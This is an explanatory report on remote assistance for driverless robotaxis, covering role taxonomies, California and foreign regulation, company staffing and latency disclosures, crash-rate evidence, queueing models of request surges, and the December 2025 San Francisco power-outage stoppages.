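When the AVSC guideline appeared, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University for decades, told AutoVision News that it was useful and timely. He said frequent requests for help were a concern for a company's costs, not for safety. By 2026 he strongly disagreed with the idea that agents have no role in safety, an idea he traced to the same guideline (Koopman, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*).

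His alternative drops the choice between driver and assistant. Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, divides the people around an automated vehicle into six roles, each of which has an on-site and a remote version:

- An **operator** continuously controls at least one part of the driving, such as steering.
- A **supervisor** watches the automation and must step in when needed, even if the vehicle has not requested help.
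- A **decider** answers a specific question or approves a plan when the vehicle requests it.
- A **responder** handles an incident that the automation cannot, such as a crash or a stuck car.
- A person on **standby** must stay alert enough to take up another role in time.
- A **maintainer** diagnoses, repairs, charges and cleans the vehicle.

Most of what the companies call remote assistance is the decider's job. Koopman argues that a decider has a real but narrow responsibility for safety. The software requests an answer when its confidence is too low to act without one, so the answer affects what the car does, and the person giving it owes reasonable care. Identifying the color of a traffic light or the type of object in the road is also ordinarily part of driving.

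*Taxonomy on Remote Human Input Systems* had found the same difficulty in J3016 five years earlier. The standard counts classifying objects as part of the dynamic driving task, all of which the ADS must perform. Read strictly, the standard bars an agent from supplying a classification to the ADS, yet in J3016's own example an agent identifies an empty bag. The companies can reply that the ADS still decides what to do with the information, but the dispute then becomes how freely the ADS can disregard it.

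The responder's role can matter even more. After a crash, the responder may have to work out whether a person is trapped under a car that has no sensors underneath and whose other sensors may be damaged. A mistake could kill someone, but J3016's categories barely cover this task, which does not involve steering.

In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman prefers a rule that holds the manufacturer responsible for negligent driving while the computer is engaged, including when the computer accepts bad advice. He warns that holding individual agents liable would turn low-paid staff into people whose main function is to take the blame. His position on the word "driver" has softened. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), he thought that any remote assistance involving vehicle motion should probably count as driving. The six-role scheme avoids the term for automated vehicles,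 which makes it easier to apply because a regulator can set duties for deciders without first proving that they drive.

In a report on operations centers, MITRE (2025), an American nonprofit that does research for the government, recommends that companies develop, test and run remote assistance as a safety-critical activity until there is enough evidence that it introduces no safety risk. The AVSC guideline starts from the opposite presumption. MITRE's is more sensible for a new fleet, because companies hold most of the evidence that would settle the matter, such as rates of wrong and late answers.

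### Smith's argument about the levels

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, questions a different part of the companies' case, the claim that their vehicles are Level 4. He wrote *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* after a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars appeared to stop in intersections and traffic lanes. Smith accepts that a car is Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help, but he says it is arguably Level 3 if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

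The reasoning is that a Level 4 system must handle its own problems. A car that stops in traffic until a person resolves the situation relies on that person much as a Level 3 car relies on its driver. This also undercuts the companies' use of the word "assistance" for such help, because J3016 allows remote assistance only at Levels 4 and 5.

Companies can cite the text of J3016 in their defense, since it accepts that a car may in some cases reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its own lane. Smith knows this and has spent four years urging SAE to add a minimum standard for where and how a car may stop. Until SAE does, his argument is stronger as a criticism of J3016 than as a finding against Waymo. He also made the argument conditionally, because he did not know what Waymo's software does while it waits.

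### Whether the vehicle can reject a wrong answer

The companies' case depends on the ADS being able to reject bad advice. The earlier account of a remote assistance session showed that a factual answer is harder for the ADS to reject than a proposed path.

The more reliable remote agents are, the less reason the software has to overrule them, including when they are wrong. To take invented numbers, suppose the software estimates a 50% chance that a traffic light is green, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. If the agent answers "green", the estimate rises to 99%. The software would still rate red as more likely only if it had been more than 99% sure of red beforehand, and then it would have had little reason to request help.

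Something like this happened in January 2024, when a Waymo car in San Francisco ran a red light because of an incorrect command from a remote agent, according to Koopman. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently while reacting to the car. Nobody reported an injury. An ADS that accepts a wrong answer about a light can still avoid a collision by braking for traffic it detects. But here the car had already failed to reject bad advice, which left its ordinary collision avoidance as the safeguard. The school bus event, examined in a later section, raises the same problem.

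Waymo's main reply is that its cars also request help as an extra check when they could confidently proceed alone. The software can then compare the answer with its own estimate. If it had put the chance of green at 95% in the example above, an agent's "red" would still cut that to about 16%, so the answer has considerable influence even when the request is only a check. Koopman argues that the person has a role in safety if the answer can change what the car does, and that the request is otherwise a waste of time.

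The San Francisco outage partially tests this reply. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo stated that its cars can treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation that it is safe to proceed. In a statement that Smith reproduces, the company acknowledged that a backlog of these requests delayed responses, which contributed to congestion. Evidently some cars waited for an answer even though Waymo had designed them to handle dark signals without one.

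The companies also cite testing in reply. Waymo confirms in every software release cycle that the system performs as designed, and the design described in that passage of its letter is to refuse unsafe path suggestions. Such testing is useful evidence about paths, but it does not show that the ADS would reject a false statement about a light, a sign or a stopped bus. Waymo could feed plausible wrong answers to the ADS in simulation and report how many the ADS acted on.

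An ADS that checks advice too strictly can refuse good advice and leave the vehicle in the road. Smith raises the possibility that during the outage the agents could reach the cars but had no recommendation the cars would accept. Tesla's last-resort control is one answer to this problem. A company has to measure both how often its cars accept wrong advice and how often they refuse good advice, since it can reduce either figure by letting the other rise.

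### What California requires

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the rules set license and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants. The state already regulated assistants to some extent before then. In earlier letters, Zoox cited a California training requirement, and Nuro noted that the department reviews its California-based agents and adds them to its permits.

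Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that manufacturers must report immobilized vehicles and certain system failures. The California DMV can also restrict where and how a fleet runs, as it did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

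Smith's argument could have legal force here, because the rules use J3016's April 2021 edition to define Levels 3 to 5. The department can rely on demonstrations, other agencies' reports and news coverage to decide whether a vehicle's features meet those definitions (California DMV), and it does not have to accept the manufacturer's label.

The Teamsters union's lawsuit over the new rules challenges the permits for heavy trucks, not the requirements for robotaxi staff, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

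Separately, an early version of California's Senate Bill 1246 required both remote drivers and remote assistants to be in the United States and hold a California license, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The version before the California Assembly Transportation Committee in June still covered both groups and set a ratio of one remote worker to five passenger vehicles. Because the bill covered assistants as well as drivers, its terms would have ruled out Waymo's agents in the Philippines for cars on California roads.

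Opponents objected to treating remote driving and remote assistance alike. *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued that the tasks differ vastly and that a fixed ratio of staff to vehicles, then one to three, ignored how often vehicles need help. According to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a release from the senator's office, the bill that reached the governor applied the location and license rules only to remote drivers.

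The ratio was also dropped from the bill. The digest published by CalMatters instead describes a duty to maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. Network capacity does not guarantee that an agent will be free, so the duty's effect will depend largely on how the state interprets it. The bill had become law by October 2026, and its operator-support requirements start in 2028 (IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026)). It also allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, regardless of what the company calls its agents.

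### Federal and foreign rules

Some US federal requirements for remote staff have so far come through permissions given to individual companies. According to Zoox's letter, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, gave Zoox an exemption that expressly allows remote guidance and requires training and reporting. In February 2026 Waymo was still urging Congress to enact a national framework for automated vehicles.

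Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving gives the remote person a defined role. A "technical supervisor" is a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve maneuvers it proposes, without having to watch it continuously. The vehicle must check any maneuver the supervisor orders. If the maneuver would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and enter a minimal risk condition. The supervisor still has legal duties, even though the vehicle must be able to reject their advice. A 2022 ordinance added qualification requirements, and separate rules for remote driving took effect in December 2025.

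European Union Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, bars remote intervention operators from driving. France still requires these operators to be authorized and hold a license for the category of vehicle, according to DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry. French regulators therefore accept that the ADS does the driving but still regulate the adviser's competence, which the companies' argument does not rule out.

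The test in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is closer to Koopman's concept of a supervisor. A vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. For journeys with no responsible person on board, the Act provides for licensed operators, companies that must detect and respond to problems during the trip. The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations, and in 2025 the government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. The British standards body's vocabulary (BSI, 2023) excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from remote assistance, but lists safety, comfort and continuing the trip among the things remote assistance supports.

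In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines that allow fully automated taxis to use remote safety operators instead of someone on board, in designated areas and with the city government's consent. The company must have at least one remote operator for every three vehicles.

A United Nations working group on automated driving failed to agree on definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". A proposal in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would define both terms as help with tactical decisions while the ADS performs the entire driving task. The proposal cites the AVSC guideline, which companies wrote to describe their own practice, so that guideline may shape how governments interpret their regulations.

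## Company disclosures: staffing ratios, request rates and delays

California's new law sets no fixed staffing ratio, so American companies still decide how many remote assistance agents to put on duty. Most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from figures that Cruise released in 2023 after a newspaper story and that Waymo released in 2026 after a senator's questions.

### Cruise's figures from 2023

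In early November 2023, about a month after the San Francisco crash, The New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle. Two people familiar with the company told the newspaper that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, responded on the forum Hacker News, in a discussion under a headline alleging that the company relied on human operators.

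Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* includes Vogt's post and the CNBC report that followed. Vogt wrote that agents assisted the cars 2 to 4% of the time on average. He said the newspaper's mileage figure counted how often a car opened a session, not how often a person changed what the car did. Cars often opened a session before it was certain that they would need help, and many resolved the problem before an agent looked.

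A Cruise spokesperson then told CNBC that a car opened a remote assistance session every 4 to 5 miles, not every 2.5. Agents answered more than 98% of sessions within 3 seconds, and Cruise had roughly one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles. In Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, the spokesperson says that cars requested help when, for example, construction blocked their path or they could not identify an object.

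A rate of one request every 4 to 5 miles is fairly credible, because anonymous insiders and a company defending itself gave overlapping figures. It also fits Vogt's percentage. At an assumed average of 15 mph, a car takes 16 to 20 minutes to cover 4 to 5 miles, and 2 to 4% of that time is 19 to 48 seconds, which would be the average session length. Vogt said many sessions took only seconds, so others must have lasted a good deal longer.

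The 3-second figure is harder to interpret because Cruise did not define "answered". If sessions lasted tens of seconds on average, the word probably meant that an agent had joined the session. In that case, the response time would be longer than 3 seconds.

The figure also means that up to one session in 50 had a longer wait. For 100 cars driving at 10 mph, that would be up to four or five slow sessions an hour. Cruise did not say how long those waits lasted, but a 4-minute stop in traffic is a much bigger problem than a 4-second one.

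### How both Cruise ratios can be true

The figures of one and a half workers per vehicle and one agent for every 15 to 20 vehicles can both be true, because the first includes many kinds of employees and the second includes only the agents on duty at a given moment.

A fleet of 200 cars, about the number Cruise had in San Francisco when it stopped driverless service, would need 300 workers at 1.5 workers per vehicle. At one agent for every 15 to 20 vehicles, it would need 10 to 13 agents on duty, even with every car on the road. But a week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk staffed day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. The company would therefore employ about 42 to 56 agents.

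That leaves roughly 250 workers for other jobs. Vogt believed the newspaper's figure included the people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars. He expected Cruise to need fewer of them per vehicle as the fleet grew.

The 1.5 figure is useful for judging whether a robotaxi costs less to run than a taxi with a driver, but much less useful for judging whether an agent will be free when a car needs one.

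### Waymo's 70 agents

On 17 February 2026, Waymo announced that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half of its agents work in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan. Of the seven companies that wrote to Markey, only Waymo gave the number of agents on duty.

Dividing 3,000 vehicles by 70 agents gives about 43 vehicles per agent, yet Waymo's letter to Markey lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among the details it considers confidential. Markey had asked for internal policies on ratios, and Waymo plans its staffing from request rates that it tracks by city and time of day. It may have been protecting those planning rules rather than the overall average, in which case the figure of 43 might not describe any particular city or hour.

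The ratio changes again if it counts all agents employed instead of only those on duty. By the same arithmetic as for Cruise, staffing 70 desks around the clock takes about 294 people, or one employed agent for every 10 vehicles. A critic and a supporter could therefore describe the same operation accurately with different ratios, either 43 vehicles per agent on duty or 10 per agent employed.

A Waymo agent sees a car only after the car requests help, so the ratio does not mean that each agent watches 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* nonetheless describes the agents as "overseeing" some 3,000 robotaxis.

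Many of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any moment. The fleet drove just over 4 million miles a week, or about 8 mph per car averaged over all 168 hours. If cars average 15 mph while on the road, about half the fleet was out at a typical moment, and there were about 23 cars on the road per agent. If they average 10 mph, there were about 34.

The ratio also doesn't measure the work involved. Checking whether a cabin is clean takes less judgment than suggesting a path around an obstacle, and the ADS resolves most requests before an agent answers. Agents also hold different certifications, so the 70 are not interchangeable. If, hypothetically, only 15 of them could suggest paths, there would be 200 vehicles per agent for those requests.

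A low ratio of vehicles to agents does not prove that an operation is safe, because a company might employ many agents out of caution or because its cars need a lot of help. Vogt wrote that Cruise deliberately overstaffed its small fleet to handle local bursts of requests.

### Miles per agent-hour

Measuring miles driven per agent-hour avoids the problem of parked cars. Waymo has 70 agents on duty at any time, which amounts to 70 × 168 = 11,760 agent-hours a week. Its fleet drives 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles per agent-hour.

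Cruise did not publish a comparable weekly total, so the table estimates miles per agent-hour from its staffing ratio and an assumed speed. The spokesperson gave the ratio in answer to a question about vehicles on the road, so the calculation multiplies 15 to 20 vehicles per agent by their average speed, including stops. The table uses average speeds of 10 and 15 mph. Cruise (2022) had asked California for permission to carry passengers driverless at up to 35 mph, which would put the ceiling at 525 to 700 miles per agent-hour, but no taxi in city traffic averages its top speed.

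| Measure | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per agent, as disclosed or implied | 15 to 20, on the road | 43, whole fleet |
| Vehicles on the road per agent | 15 to 20 | 34 at 10 mph, 23 at 15 mph |
| Miles per agent-hour | 150 to 200 at 10 mph, 225 to 300 at 15 mph | 340 |

Based on the disclosed ratios, a Waymo agent appears to support two to three times as many cars as a Cruise agent did. Measured in miles driven per agent, Waymo's advantage is smaller, at 1.1 to 2.3 times. Cruise would have matched Waymo if its cars had averaged 17 to 23 mph, but that is fast for a city taxi that stops at lights and for passengers, so Waymo's agents probably did cover more driving.

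This measure also has weaknesses. Waymo's 70 agents include its Event Response Team, which handles crashes, so fewer than 70 people answer ordinary requests. Freeway driving adds miles quickly and may produce fewer requests per mile than city driving. The calculation also assumes the same staffing at every hour, although demand for rides varies during the day.

The February count appears to be the latest Waymo has published for its agents, while the service has kept growing. In February, Waymo provided just over 400,000 paid trips a week across all its cities. In September 2026, it provided about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone, according to state data reported by Hubbard. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, notes that the company does not disclose exact fleet sizes or the number of vehicles in service.

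Waymo would need about 93 agents on duty to keep the ratio at 43 vehicles per agent with a fleet of 4,000, and about 467 with the 20,000 vehicles it plans for the end of 2027. It probably does not intend to keep the ratio fixed, because it told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially and that it expected the improvement to continue. A higher ratio could mean that cars need less help or that they wait longer for it. Readers would need the request rate and the response time to tell which, and Waymo publishes neither in usable detail.

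### The Markey investigation

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to each of the seven companies. In one, he asked how often vehicles opened remote assistance sessions, per mile or per trip, and what share of those sessions led to human input that altered the vehicle's driving plan. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven companies refused to give the frequency, despite follow-up inquiries from his staff.

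Several companies cited commercial secrecy as the reason for withholding their request rates. Waymo's letter describes these rates as trade secrets that would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and plans for growth. Tesla left the question about request rates out of its reply and wrote that answering some of Markey's inquiries would reveal highly sensitive trade secrets. Nuro was also concerned about security and privacy. Aurora wrote that the frequency of requests varied, and offered a private briefing on matters it considered proprietary.

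May Mobility argued that publishing the rate could mislead people because its rate changes constantly as the technology improves, and because the industry has no standard way to count sessions, so companies' numbers are not comparable. Waymo similarly argued that the raw number of requests is not material to judging the ADS, because the vehicle resolves most of them itself.

Markey's office was not persuaded and replied that companies making bold claims about safety should tell the public how often their vehicles rely on people. It singled out Tesla because Tesla's agents can drive a car remotely. Markey also asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance practices, and Axios reported that he was working on legislation.

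The companies are right that raw session counts are not comparable, since their cars request help in different circumstances. But in the second half of his question, Markey asked about sessions in which a person's input altered the driving plan. This largely meets the companies' objection because it excludes cleanliness checks and requests that the ADS resolved by itself. Counts of these sessions could be compared if the companies defined them the same way.

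Trade secrecy is a better reason for withholding a breakdown by city and hour than for withholding a single national average. Cruise published its average in 2023, though it was in serious trouble at the time. A regulator could also collect the detailed figures confidentially.

Markey's office overreaches when it treats frequent requests as a sign that a company's claims about autonomy are unfounded. A cautious ADS may request help often and drive safely while it waits. A falling request rate may mean that the ADS has improved, or that it no longer detects situations in which it needs help. The rate is informative only alongside counts of wrong answers and of times a vehicle should have requested help but did not.

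### Network delays and missing response times

The companies were more willing to report latency. The table lists the one-way times from their letters and those they later gave Markey's staff.

| Company | Typical latency (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to agent, 80 from agent to vehicle | Not published |
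| Nuro | 200 | Not published |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | 150 from US centers, 250 from abroad | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 |

These delays cannot be used to rank the companies. Motional has the longest single delay, but its two directions add up to 380 milliseconds, while Waymo's round trip to the Philippines takes 500 milliseconds if its delay is the same both ways. Motional's delays probably differ by direction because the car sends video, while the agent returns only a short message.

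Waymo reports median delays, so half of its transmissions take longer, by an unknown amount. The worst-case delays reported by May Mobility and Zoox presumably exclude lost connections, which can last far longer than half a second.

Markey's office saw the spread as a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold. It also noted that Waymo's latency is two-thirds higher from abroad than from its US centers, and saw this as undermining the company's claim that physical distance matters less than the network. Waymo had supported that claim by noting that its US centers have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Both observations can be correct, since an ocean crossing may add a delay that a domestic route does not.

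The office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that no research or federal standard had established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

Markey asked for the average and worst-case time from a vehicle's request until a person began to interact with it, and from the person's input until the vehicle acted on it. The first interval includes the wait for a free agent as well as network delay. Most of the companies replied with transmission times, which his office then compared.

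Waymo gave only a rough average of some seconds for the full exchange, and no worst case. Cruise's claim that agents answered 98% of sessions within 3 seconds is vague, but it is more informative than anything in the seven letters because it indicates how often waits were long.

The companies almost certainly have better data. Motional evaluates its agents partly on how long they take to connect to a request and resolve it, and Waymo measures its agents' correctness and handling time. Each could publish the wait times for the slowest 1% of requests without revealing how its software works.

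### Crash rates as evidence about the whole system

Waymo publishes much more about crashes than about remote assistance. On 24 September 2026, it announced results for all its driverless miles through June in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, a total of 271.3 million miles according to its safety data hub. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same places, and weights the human rates toward the areas where it drives most.

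| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found a smaller advantage in an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 through 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, but a higher rate than humans in Austin. The institute's study covered an earlier period and included less severe crashes, so its results do not contradict Waymo's.

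Both comparisons cover cars that had remote support available throughout, and they include crashes whether the ADS was driving alone, waiting for an agent or following an agent's suggestion. According to the hub, remote assistance is part of what allows Waymo to grow safely. The low rates are therefore good evidence that the vehicles and their human support combined are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on those streets. They do not show how much of the result is due to the agents, or whether agents caused some crashes and prevented others.

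Comparing crashes during remote assistance sessions with crashes at other times would not settle this either, because cars request help in unusual places, such as roadworks and blocked streets, where the risk may be higher whatever the agent does. A fairer test would compare similar situations in which help came quickly, slowly or not at all. It would have to use minor crashes and near misses, because the published rates imply only about three serious-injury crashes in the whole record.

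Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes (88 against an expected 169). In some of the front-to-rear crashes, a driver may have hit a Waymo car that had stopped to wait for an agent. The hub counts collisions with stopped cars, but it does not show how many of those cars had a remote assistance session open.

These rates omit some failures of remote assistance. A car that blocks an ambulance while it waits for an answer may cause harm without a collision. The hub also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle, to match the way human-driven cars are counted in police data. In January 2024, a moped rider fell after a remote agent gave a wrong answer about a red light. The hub would exclude that incident if the moped never touched the car.

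The rates also combine years of driving under different software releases, fleet sizes and staffing levels. If Waymo ran more cars per agent and waits became longer, the older miles would dilute any early rise in crashes. Quarterly crash rates, published with the number of agents on duty and the longest waits, would show such a rise sooner.

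## Queueing models and mass stoppages: when many vehicles ask at once

The wait for a remote assistance agent depends on the staffing ratio, how often cars request help, how long each answer takes, and whether the requests arrive one by one or all together. Telephone companies faced the same problem a century ago, and call centers still use their mathematics to decide how many people to schedule for a shift.

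### Offered load and the Erlang C formula

The offered load is the average number of agents that incoming requests would keep busy:

a = λ / μ

Here λ is the number of requests that arrive each minute, and μ the number one agent can answer in a minute. Suppose 40 cars each need help once every 25 minutes, and each answer takes one minute. Then λ is 40 / 25 = 1.6, μ is 1, and the offered load is 1.6.

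One agent would fall further behind every minute. Two agents can keep up, and each would be busy 80% of the time, but some cars would still wait because requests do not arrive at even intervals. Erlang C, a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang published in 1917, gives the probability P that a request finds every agent busy. Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, applies it to remote support for cars. With m agents on duty, it can be written in two parts:

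P = B / (F + B)

- F = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ⁻¹/(m−1)! covers the cases in which at least one agent is free.
- B = (aᵐ/m!) × m/(m − a) covers the cases in which all of them are busy.

The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to the number before it, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. For 40 cars and two agents, F is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 and B is (1.6²/2) × 2/0.4 = 6.4. P is therefore 6.4/9, so 71% of requests have to wait. The average wait over all requests, P / (μ(m − a)), is 1.78 minutes, or 107 seconds.

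The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that any agent can take any request, and that every car waits until it gets an answer. The table gives its results for other cases, again with answers that take one minute on average.

| Agents on duty | Average wait, agents 30% busy | 80% busy | 95% busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 seconds | 107 seconds | 555 seconds |
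| 10 | Under 0.1 seconds | 12 seconds | 99 seconds |
| 70 | Under 0.1 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 10 seconds |

Waits grow steeply near full load because m − a, the spare capacity, shrinks toward zero. When two agents go from 80% busy to 95% busy, their work grows by less than a fifth, but the average wait becomes five times as long. Their spare capacity falls from 0.4 of an agent to 0.1, so a cluster of requests takes about four times as long to clear, and the next cluster is more likely to arrive before they have finished.

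Pooling helps because a rush in one place often coincides with a lull in another. Seventy agents in one pool can be 95% busy and still answer sooner than ten agents who are 80% busy. But a large pool can tempt operators to run close to capacity. At 95%, only 3.5 of the seventy agents are free on average, so a 6% rise in requests across all locations would exceed capacity, and the queue would keep growing for as long as the rise lasted.

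### How busy Cruise's agents were

Cruise's 2023 figures suggest that its agents were busy roughly 30% to 80% of the time. The low end is for an agent helping 15 vehicles for 2% of the time each (15 × 2% = 30%), and the high end is for 20 vehicles at 4% each (20 × 4% = 80%).

In a pool of ten agents who are each busy 80% of the time, 41% of requests would arrive when no agent was free. With sessions of 48 seconds, the upper estimate from Cruise's figures, those requests would wait 24 seconds on average. Cruise said its agents answered more than 98% of sessions within 3 seconds, so they were probably busy much less than 80% of the time, unless Cruise used "answered" loosely.

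### Goodall's 19,072 operators

Noah Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, estimated that the United States would need 19,072 remote operators if all its driving were automated. That is fewer than one for every 200 people who now drive for a living.

He had no public data on requests for help, so he used the rate at which Waymo's test cars left automated mode in California in 2018, which works out to once every 397 hours at the average speed of American traffic. He assumed that each request would take five minutes and that 25.3 million vehicles would be on the road at the daytime peak. He also set a strict target that a vehicle should find every operator busy no more often than an airline pilot becomes incapacitated in flight, which means only about one request in 11,000 may wait.

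The 19,072 operators are the total staff across all shifts. By the same formula, about 5,600 of them would be on duty at the daytime peak, each busy 95% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the request rate. Cruise's cars opened a session every 4 to 5 miles, more than a thousand times as often as once in 397 hours. If all 25.3 million vehicles needed help 2 to 4% of the time, they would need between half a million and a million agents at once.

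It is even more sensitive to the assumption that requests are independent. Goodall's vehicles would make about 5,300 requests in five minutes at the daytime peak, and that number would typically vary by only 73 by chance. A reserve of fewer than 300 operators can absorb that variation. If a shared cause led 1% of the vehicles to request help within the same five minutes, the operators would face 253,000 requests.

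Goodall tested an emergency modeled on the evacuation of Manhattan on 11 September 2001. He added a million vehicles to the peak hour and found that operators could nearly cope, with average waits of 8 seconds at night and less than a second by day. But he did not model harder driving conditions. Each vehicle still requested help only once every 397 hours, so the extra million vehicles added about 42 requests a minute nationwide.

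Goodall drops that assumption in a later paper, *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which considers how a government might halt all automated vehicles in a city, for example by closing its roads on digital maps. If the cars had no controls for passengers, remote staff would have to drive them. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at an average moment, so that many requests could arrive together, more than even the full 19,072 operators could take at once. If the 5,600 operators on duty at the daytime peak ignored the rest of the country and spent five minutes on each car, they would need more than two hours.

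### A surge, worked through

In this invented example, whose scale is realistic for one city, traffic lights fail across a district where 600 driverless cars are working. Each car sends a confirmation request every two minutes, each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, and 70 agents are available.

- Requests arrive at 600 / 2 = 300 a minute.
- Each agent can answer two a minute, so 70 agents can answer 140.
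- The queue grows by 300 − 140 = 160 a minute.

Erlang C cannot give a wait here, because the offered load is 150 agents and only 70 are on duty.

The queue's growth would soon slow, because a car that is already waiting does not reach another dark signal. The queue would level off at about 250 cars, each waiting nearly two minutes, while agents helped another 70. More than half the fleet would then be stopped at any moment, much of it at intersections. Stopped cars can also block others and cause them to request help, which would make matters worse, but the calculation leaves this out.

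### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo (2026) reported in its filing to the CPUC that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 pm. The city's police, fire, emergency and transit departments gave their account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The timeline below combines the two accounts.

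| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark. Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble for several hours. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the way. |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo begins returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power. |
| 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and agents' answers slow down. |
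| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo's emergency hotline about a disabled car that has stopped an ambulance. |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher has been on hold for at least eight minutes about a car blocking a fire crew. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about stopped cars. |

Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But as their requests for confirmation piled up, some cars waited at dark intersections on already congested streets. Waymo has not explained why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set shortly before 5 pm, which may have made the intersections harder to interpret.

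Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The stops involved 829 cars. In more than 96% of the stops, the car ended up driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo cautions that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops.

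The city traced 42 separate incidents to driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Stopped Waymo cars blocked transit vehicles in seven incidents and held one vehicle up for 41 minutes. The departments believe the true numbers were higher, because staff in an emergency put their main duties ahead of record-keeping.

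A second queue formed on Waymo's hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. California's rule requiring companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds came four months later.

### Explanations and official follow-up

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment, and that they worked during smaller outages but did not suit a fleet of its current size. The company has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they request confirmation less often. Staff can mark an area as blacked out, and a sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert.

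In a Fortune article (2025), Koopman blames management more than software, calling the event an "operational management failure" and arguing that Waymo should have suspended service earlier. The timeline supports him, because Waymo knew about dark signals from noon and about its own power losses by 3 pm, but kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after the requests surged.

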